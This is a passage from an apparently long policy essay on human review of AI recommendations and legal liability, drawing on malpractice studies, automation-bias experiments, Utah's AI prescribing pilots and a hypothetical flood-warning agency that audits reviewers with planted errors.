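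The birth records also suggest that fear of lawsuits can lead doctors to do less. Caps on damages raised caesarean sections by about 5%, and limits on joint and several liability reduced them by about 7%. Caesareans pay roughly twice as much as ordinary deliveries and take less time, so doctors had reasons to perform unnecessary ones, and the risk of a lawsuit seems to have held them back. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that Frakes and Gruber later found more caesareans among military patients who couldn't sue, with no effect on birth outcomes.

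#### A clearer standard

Changing what the law expects of doctors may matter more than changing how much they pay in damages. Some American states used to judge doctors by local custom, which protected poor care wherever it was common, but later adopted a national standard. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved when reforms to the legal standard demanded better care, but no sign that it got worse after caps on damages. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the improvement appeared in places where care had been poorer, which makes sense because doctors who already met the national standard had nothing to change.

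Frakes co-wrote the military study, the 2020 review and this one, so the three are not fully independent. They don't all reach the same conclusion, though, and both Zabinski and Black, and Currie and MacLeod, used different data to reach results more favourable to liability.

### Warnings in Italy after the L'Aquila trial

The L'Aquila convictions gave Italian officials a reason to protect themselves, and the surest way for an adviser to avoid giving advice that a court might later condemn is to resign. Within a day or so of the verdict in October 2012, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the Major Risks Commission, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. Other members left too.

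The best-known example of caution came three months later, after a magnitude 4.8 earthquake shook Garfagnana, a mountainous part of Tuscany, on 25 January 2013. On the evening of 31 January, after further tremors, civil protection officials passed on an assessment from the national geophysics institute that more shocks were possible. Local mayors urged people to leave their homes, and thousands spent the night in cars and shelters. No damaging earthquake came that night, but one of about magnitude 5 struck nearby in June.

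Many commentators blamed the evacuation on fear of prosecution, which is plausible given the timing, but nobody knows what the same officials would have done without the trial. One reason to doubt the explanation is that in January 1985, 27 years before the L'Aquila verdict, the Italian government ordered a much larger evacuation of Garfagnana because of a possible earthquake, which didn't come either. The 2013 alert may also have been good advice, since L'Aquila had shown that a swarm of tremors can end in a destructive earthquake. To measure the trial's effect, researchers would have to compare how often officials issued alerts after similar tremors before and after 2012. The resignations are firmer evidence, because Maiani gave the verdict as his reason, but only a handful of people resigned.

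#### What false alarms cost

If liability does lead to needless warnings, the harm depends on whether people start ignoring warnings. Research on American tornado warnings has produced conflicting results. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

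JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States and found that the actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they said they took shelter. People barely knew the rate, and generally thought warnings were more accurate than they are.

Simmons and Sutter have the better measure, because they used deaths rather than what people say about themselves. But areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths, such as having weaker houses or more storms at night. Neither study examined liability. At most, they show how officials who over-warn might harm the public, and an official who fears only missing a disaster has no reason to consider that harm.

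### Experiments with people checking machines

Doctors and forecasters mostly use their own judgment, while a reviewer starts from a machine's recommendation. In the classic experiment on accountability and automation bias, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes gave wrong advice. The researchers told some of the students that they would have to explain and justify their performance afterwards.

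Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer of both kinds of error. Those who had to answer for something else, such as how quickly they responded, did not show the same improvement. This is discouraging for workplaces like Cigna, where the dashboard tracked how fast doctors worked.

Professionals may respond less to such instructions. In an earlier experiment with airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that telling pilots they were accountable made little difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they were told, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

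#### Paying people to be accurate

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers looked at tables from company reports and decided whether an AI system had read the greenhouse gas emissions correctly. The researchers had written the supposed AI suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They offered half the workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%.

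The bonus did not improve accuracy. It was small, worth an average of 7.5 pence on top of the £1.95 fee to a worker with a one-in-ten chance of winning. Workers caught 82% of errors in which the AI had garbled a number, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. This suggests that a bigger bonus might not have helped much either, because workers who don't know the rules can't catch those errors by trying harder.

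The experiment also required some workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, and these workers rejected fewer. They let more of the AI's errors through but wrongly changed fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The same pattern would be bad for the flood agency, because a missed flood does far more harm than a needless second look. If an agency responds to legal risk by requiring a written explanation for every rejection but none for an approval, its staff could reject fewer recommendations and miss more floods.

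*Raising the Stakes* (2024) used money and time limits to pressure people who were identifying fake reviews with help from an AI system. The pressure sometimes improved and sometimes worsened their use of the AI's advice, depending on the kind of explanation the AI gave. The task had no real consequences, so the result is weak evidence about liability, but it is a reason not to assume that more pressure always improves judgment.

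#### Saying "I don't know"

Reviewers who can't judge a recommendation should say so and pass the case on. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether people admit they don't know when they are free to decline a question. Participants working alone declined 36% of the time in one experiment and 44% in another. Those who could consult an AI declined far less often, even though declining carried no penalty.

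Paying participants for accuracy did not restore caution in those who had AI advice. Their confidence stayed at about 76 on the researchers' scale, while participants without AI advice became somewhat more confident when paid, going from 29.6 to 37.7. If liability works like a payment for accuracy, it may do little to make reviewers who already feel sure more careful. The comparison is loose, because losing a licence is much worse than missing a small reward.

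#### Do people with a real stake behave differently?

Most of these participants had no expertise in the task and no stake in it beyond a small fee. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives some reason to think this matters. It lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't used experts on tasks from their own work, and where studies of that type did find bias, it was much weaker. The survey suggests that participants in the other studies lacked a reason to check properly. But experts also know more, so these comparisons can't separate motivation from competence, and the results from Beck and colleagues suggest that competence explains much of the difference.

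*Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), based on interviews with small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, reports that people checked AI output most when they expected someone outside the business to challenge it. One sales and marketing lead looked for sources even when the output seemed right, to have "the reference points to defend what it has outputted". Attaching sources can protect the person who uses the output, but it is only a real check if that person reads them.

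Doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) thought their own clinical judgment was still the best protection for patients and themselves. They also worried that in a busy hospital they would default to the AI's decision, and they expected their defensive habits to change, including what they write in patients' records. They were predicting their own behaviour, but their predictions fit the mock-jury results, which give doctors reason to record agreement with the AI and to explain any disagreement at length.

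The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. There is still little direct evidence on legal liability. A registered experiment, *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, varies whether people are accountable for an AI tool's errors when they forecast product demand, but it is due to run until December 2027.

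### Which pressure improves checking, and on whom

Pressure worked when it was aimed at something specific. Students checked better when they knew beforehand that they would have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Doctors delivered babies more safely when their liability depended more on their own conduct, and treatment seems to have improved where the law raised the standard it required. In the military, the general possibility of a lawsuit led to many more tests with no measurable gain in health. Zabinski and Black's results are a reason not to dismiss even this general threat, but it looks like an expensive way to prevent errors.

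All of these people could do something about the errors they had to answer for, but the flood agency's duty officer often can't. Suppose the officer, fearing blame, spends the available 40 minutes on ten proper reviews and approves the other 110 recommendations unread. If proper reviews catch 60% of errors and the officer picks the ten at random, the officer will catch only 5% of the errors in the shift, half as many as the hurried reviews did. To catch at least as many as those did, the officer would have to choose sections at least twice as likely as average to contain an error.

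Pressure on the agency could change the roster, and pressure on the developer could reduce the number of errors that reach the officer. The evidence for either is mostly indirect. Currie and MacLeod, and Zabinski and Black, studied liability rules that applied to hospitals as well as doctors. Some of the safer care probably came from better organisation, but neither study separates that effect from doctors taking more care. No experiment described here made an organisation liable for its reviewers' working conditions and then counted the errors the reviewers caught. The case for aiming liability at deployers therefore rests more on their power to change those conditions than on proof that liability would lead them to do so.

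## Designing a sign-off point and the liability rule behind it

A deployer has to decide whether a person should approve a recommendation, what that person sees, how long they have and who can stop the system. Legislators and courts decide who pays when the arrangement fails, which affects how much care the deployer takes with those choices.

### Which decisions need a sign-off?

In purely financial terms, a review is worth having if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose again that a reviewer's time costs €1 a minute, a four-minute review catches 60% of errors, and each uncaught error does €20,000 of harm. The review then pays for itself if at least one recommendation in 3,000 is wrong. If each error does €2 million of harm, the threshold falls to one in 300,000. When errors are too rare for the review to pay for itself, the deployer would do better to spend the money on testing the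 system.

This calculation leaves out the wishes of the people affected. Someone who is refused a benefit may reasonably want a person to consider the case, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. The calculation also leaves out whether anyone can undo a mistake, which determines whether a check afterwards would be enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the state is less willing to test AI in medicine when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse.

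Deployers can also let the AI choose which cases a person sees. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Michael Bernstein, who led the mock-jury experiments on radiologists, describes software that scores each scan and sends only those above a threshold to a radiologist. Lowering the threshold reduces missed abnormalities but gives radiologists more scans to read. A hospital that chooses the threshold should be responsible for the scans that no radiologist reads.

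### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who has to record a judgment before seeing the recommendation can't simply agree with it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in Harvard's JOLT Digest, gives the example of a judge who must enter reasons before seeing a defendant's risk score, then reconcile the two if they conflict. Bernstein says incorrect AI output can lead radiologists into errors they would not otherwise have made. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had first read the scan without the AI.

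Having the reviewer judge a case before seeing the recommendation takes extra time, and it is pointless when the reviewer can't assess the case without the AI. A quicker option is to do this in only a random tenth of cases. That would show how often the flood agency's duty officer and the system agree independently, though it would protect only those cases from the system's influence.

An officer in a hurry could defeat this by always entering "no warning", which is usually right, and then adopting whatever the system recommends. The agency would notice that the first judgments never varied and that every revision matched the system's recommendation.

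### What the reviewer sees and how fast the cases arrive

The officer needs the river gauges, the rainfall forecast and the number of people at risk on the same screen as the recommendation. Htin would also require systems to show when they are operating outside the conditions they were trained on, and which data most influenced the result. The warning about conditions is more useful because the officer can see which cases need attention. If the most influential gauge is broken, highlighting it may only make a wrong answer more convincing.

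More information also takes longer to read. At 20 seconds per recommendation, a fuller screen mostly gives the officer more to ignore.

A reviewer who spends four minutes on each case can review at most 15 an hour, without breaks or other duties. A legal cap on cases per hour would be easy to enforce, but it would treat simple and difficult cases alike, and a reviewer could satisfy it by leaving each case open until enough time had passed. Measuring how many errors reviewers catch at different speeds would be a better way to set the pace.

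### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

To measure this, the agency can put recommendations it knows to be wrong into the officer's ordinary queue:

1. Someone outside the control room prepares the errors, using past cases and including both obvious and subtle ones.
2. The agency tells officers that it plants errors, but not when.
3. If an officer approves one, the software blocks the approval and restores the correct recommendation.
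4. The agency counts the planted errors caught and also, to expose officers who reject everything, the correct recommendations wrongly overridden.

Suppose officers working at 20 seconds per case catch 3 of 30 planted errors, or 10%. With so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. If officers given four minutes per case catch 18 of 30, or 60%, the interval is about 41% to 77%. The intervals don't overlap, so the agency can be fairly confident that officers catch more errors at the slower pace, provided the two sets of errors were equally hard to spot.

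Thirty planted errors are too few to rank individual officers. An officer who caught 15 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 69% for their catch rate, so the agency couldn't tell that officer apart from one who caught 18. Estimating a catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 planted errors.

Planting errors too often would distort the result. At one every other shift, planting 30 errors would take 60 shifts. The officer would review 7,200 recommendations in that time, and about seven would be genuinely wrong if the system errs once in 1,000. The officer would therefore see about five times as many errors as usual and might become more alert. The agency should also stop planting errors when rivers are high, to avoid distracting anyone during a real flood, so it would need simulations to find out how officers perform in those conditions.

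### A redesigned shift

The agency could give four minutes each to the 30 recommendations the system is least certain about. Review would then take two hours of the eight-hour shift instead of 40 minutes, so the agency would have to remove 80 minutes of other duties. Across three shifts a day, the extra time equals nearly one more full-time officer, or about €55,000 a year, compared with about €330,000 for reviewing everything properly.

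The benefit depends on how many of the errors fall among those 30. The table is again based on the assumptions that 24 of an officer's 24,000 recommendations in a year are wrong, that quick reviews catch 10% of the errors they cover, and that slow reviews catch 60%.

| What the officer reviews | Time per shift | Errors caught per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 120, for 20 seconds each | 40 minutes | 2.4 |
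| 30 chosen at random, for 4 minutes each | 2 hours | 3.6 |
| The 30 most uncertain, if they contain 70% of errors | 2 hours | 10.1 |
| All 120, for 4 minutes each | 8 hours | 14.4 |

The drawback is that nobody checks the other 90 recommendations. In the third row, about seven errors a year would fall among them, and quick reviews would have caught fewer than one of those. The redesign would do worse than the current shift only if the uncertain group, which makes up a quarter of the recommendations, contained less than a sixth of the errors. That could happen if the system is most confident when it is wrong, for instance because a gauge has stuck at a low reading.

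Spot checks would rarely reveal such a problem. If the officer also reviewed three of the other 90 in every shift, the 600 extra checks a year would have only about a one-in-five chance of including a real error. The agency would learn more by comparing all 90 with later river levels, which takes little computing.

A fixed limit of 30 would also be dangerous in a storm, when the system may be uncertain about most of the river. The agency should call in a second officer once the number of uncertain sections passes a set level. It should also give priority to sections where many people live, even if the system is fairly sure about them.

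### What the record must contain

The record needs to include the system version, the first and final judgments, and the timestamps, file logs and screen images that help show whether a review was real. The 90 automatic decisions should be recorded as automatic, without the officer's name.

The agency should ask for the same short explanation for approvals and rejections, so that neither is easier. Detailed logs may lead staff to write with a future judge in mind or to resent the surveillance. Recording most of the log automatically would save staff time, and keeping test results out of pay decisions would give them less reason to game the tests.

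### Who can stop the system

The duty officer will often be the first person to notice that something is wrong, which is a good reason to let the officer pause the system without asking anyone. A needless pause could leave thousands of people without warnings, but the agency can reduce that risk by keeping a manual procedure ready and practising it. Restarting should require a second person, because the officer may be under pressure to get the system running again.

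If nobody ever uses the power to pause, even in drills, staff may believe that using it would get them into trouble.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of human approval. On 5 October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which AI prescribes acne creams and gels to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

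- A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it.
- The AI then issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards. Accounts differ on whether this stage ends at the 500th patient or covers 500 more.
- After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

The state's own description is stricter. Under it, two independent physicians must approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance, a pilot needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians across hundreds of cases, with no failure of the rules that block unsuitable patients, such as those who are pregnant. The final stage consists of monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions. This is the better design because a pilot advances based on its results instead of its number of patients. If 100 patients pass without a dangerous prescription, the true rate of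 dangerous prescriptions could still be as high as nearly 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If 600 do, it could still be as high as about 0.5%.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of safety, though. A physician who approved every recommendation without reading it would produce 100% agreement and help the company advance. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully they checked. Planting errors in the recommendations during the first stage would show how carefully clinicians review them.

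Doctronic's earlier pilot of AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah has the same weakness. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) provides for review of 250 patients' renewals beforehand and 1,000 afterwards, then 5% to 10% each month. The company logs every decision point in the AI system. But the first phase's benchmarks would not identify a careless reviewer, because they measure only how often the AI approves renewals, how often physicians agree, and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy.

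Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The 9% disagreement suggests that they were reading the recommendations before signing off. The sample was small and the physicians worked with the company, so the state has begun an independent review. It has also changed the rule for advancing, which now requires 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. That is sensible, because success with blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence of success with antidepressants.

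#### The doctor whose name is on the prescription

In Nolla's later stages, no doctor signs off beforehand, but every prescription is still issued under a physician's licence. If physicians audit only 10% of prescriptions, the other 90% are issued under the name of a physician who may never have seen them. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic, while the licensing standards for physicians in these pilots remain unchanged. The physician could therefore become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they had little control over.

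Other terms reduce this danger. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring its system and may not disclaim liability for physical or medical harm in its terms of service. Companies must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure, and patients keep their right to sue. These terms protect patients well, but they don't set the physician's share of a settlement.

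The pilots also have clear rules for stopping. A severe injury to a patient requires a report within 24 hours and returns the system to full human review, and the state can end an agreement at any time for any reason. But in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer only if the reviews were catching mistakes, and the agreement rate can't show whether they were.

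Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the software is a medical device that needs federal approval.

### Four liability rules

Each of the following rules gives somebody a reason to improve the sign-off, and also a way to avoid the expense.

| Rule | Likely evasion | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
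| Reviewer liable | Rejecting or escalating almost everything; standard notes | Overrides rise, but mostly of correct recommendations |
| Deployer liable, with no claim against staff | Moving reviews to outside contractors | Contractors sign a growing share of approvals |
| Developer strictly liable | Defining the intended use so narrowly that ordinary use breaks the instructions | The contract promises less than the advertising |
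| Safe harbour for documented review | Completing the paperwork without checking | Perfect records but few planted errors caught |

Making the reviewer liable works well for a professional who controls the work, such as a lawyer who can refuse to sign a brief. It works poorly for the duty officer, because the officer can't change the roster and because evidence from medicine suggests that a general fear of lawsuits leads to many extra tests with little measurable benefit.

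Under the second rule, victims can sue the deployer but not its staff. The deployer can change the roster and usually has more money than its staff, who can admit mistakes without risking their homes. The agency could still discipline an officer who watched films on duty, and the law could keep personal liability for deliberate harm.

The United States has had a version of this rule since 1988, when Congress largely barred negligence claims against federal employees for what they do at work and let victims sue the government instead. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that employees keep this protection even when the government is immune, which can leave the victim with nobody to sue. If the flood agency could claim that its roster was a discretionary choice, as the weather service did over its broken buoy, residents could get no compensation. A law that protects staff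 should therefore remove the agency's immunity for the way it organises reviews.

Under strict developer liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, and the developer has a reason to improve accuracy. But the developer can't see whether an agency has assigned its officer 440 minutes of other work, and if the agency pays nothing, it has less reason to reduce that workload.

A safe harbour protects a party that follows a specified procedure. It gives an honest deployer a clear standard of care in place of an uncertain one. The federal RISE Act would offer developers something similar in return for disclosure. However, protecting documented reviews is risky because writing that a gauge was checked takes less effort than checking it.

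The law could instead grant the safe harbour only to deployers whose reviewers catch enough planted errors. If the threshold were half, an agency whose reviewers catch 40% of errors on average would pass a test of 30 errors about 18% of the time, but a test of 100 only about 3% of the time. An outside body would have to choose the errors, because the agency could plant easy ones. High test scores alongside frequent missed floods would suggest that the agency had done so.

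For the flood agency, the second rule is the best starting point, as long as the agency can recover the developer's share. That rule makes the organisation that sets the conditions for review pay first, and residents don't have to prove which employee made the mistake.

### Htin's proposal for separate and joint duties

Htin would give deployers and developers different duties within negligence law, plus one they share.

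A deployer would be careless if it added a human reviewer without designing the work around human abilities. It would have to train reviewers on how the system fails as well as how it works, much as US railway regulations require training on the limits of automation. This rule fits the flood agency well, and a court could check whether the agency had complied by looking at its roster and training records.

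If an AI system caused harm that nobody could explain, courts would presume that the developer had been careless. The developer could rebut this by proving that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk, such as the framework from the US standards agency NIST. The presumption would help victims, who rarely have access to the evidence. But it would be too easy to rebut, since a developer can follow every step of such a standard and still sell software that misses floods. Test results on past floods would be better evidence of care.

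Developers and deployers would share a duty to monitor the system after release and report failures. Deployers would report major failures and near misses to a central database, and developers would have to fix known problems. The proposal doesn't specify how to divide a loss when both have broken their duties.

Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation and open-source development and fit badly with products that change after release. Europe's revised product liability rules address part of this objection, because they cover updates and exempt non-commercial open-source software. Negligence law also leaves the victims of unforeseeable accidents to bear the losses.

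Htin's own example of an AI that detects tumours invisible to doctors strengthens the case for strict liability. Its output would be almost impossible to check, so a court might find that the hospital wasn't careless for not checking it. If the developer had also followed the standard, the injured patient might get nothing.

### Protected reporting in aviation

A database of failures is useful only if people report them. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff since 1976. Their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), funds the system, but NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. If the FAA later finds that someone broke a rule, it can record the violation but generally waives the penalty, provided the person filed a report within ten days.

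The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. It also doesn't stop injured passengers from suing. Because the reports are voluntary, their number can't show how often mistakes happen. Some pilots file mainly to protect themselves, but the regulator still learns from their reports about problems it might otherwise have missed.

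A similar system for AI sign-offs could let the duty officer report a near miss, such as an approval reversed just in time, to a body independent of the agency. The agency could not punish the officer for an honest mistake reported promptly. Flooded residents could still claim compensation and see the original logs, so nobody could hide evidence by putting it in a report.

The comparison with aviation is imperfect because pilots share the danger with their passengers, which gives them a strong reason to want hazards fixed that a duty officer who lives on high ground lacks. Reports might also stay rare because a reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation often never finds out, so the agency would need to tell officers when later river levels contradict an approval.

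Protected reporting could also conflict with Htin's plan to use the database as proof that developers knew about a problem. A company has a reason to stay silent if its own reports can be used as evidence against it. One solution would be to protect the person or organisation that files a report, while treating every developer that receives it as having notice of the danger. The developer of the flood system could then no longer claim it didn't know about the snowmelt errors, but the officer who reported them would be safe from punishment.
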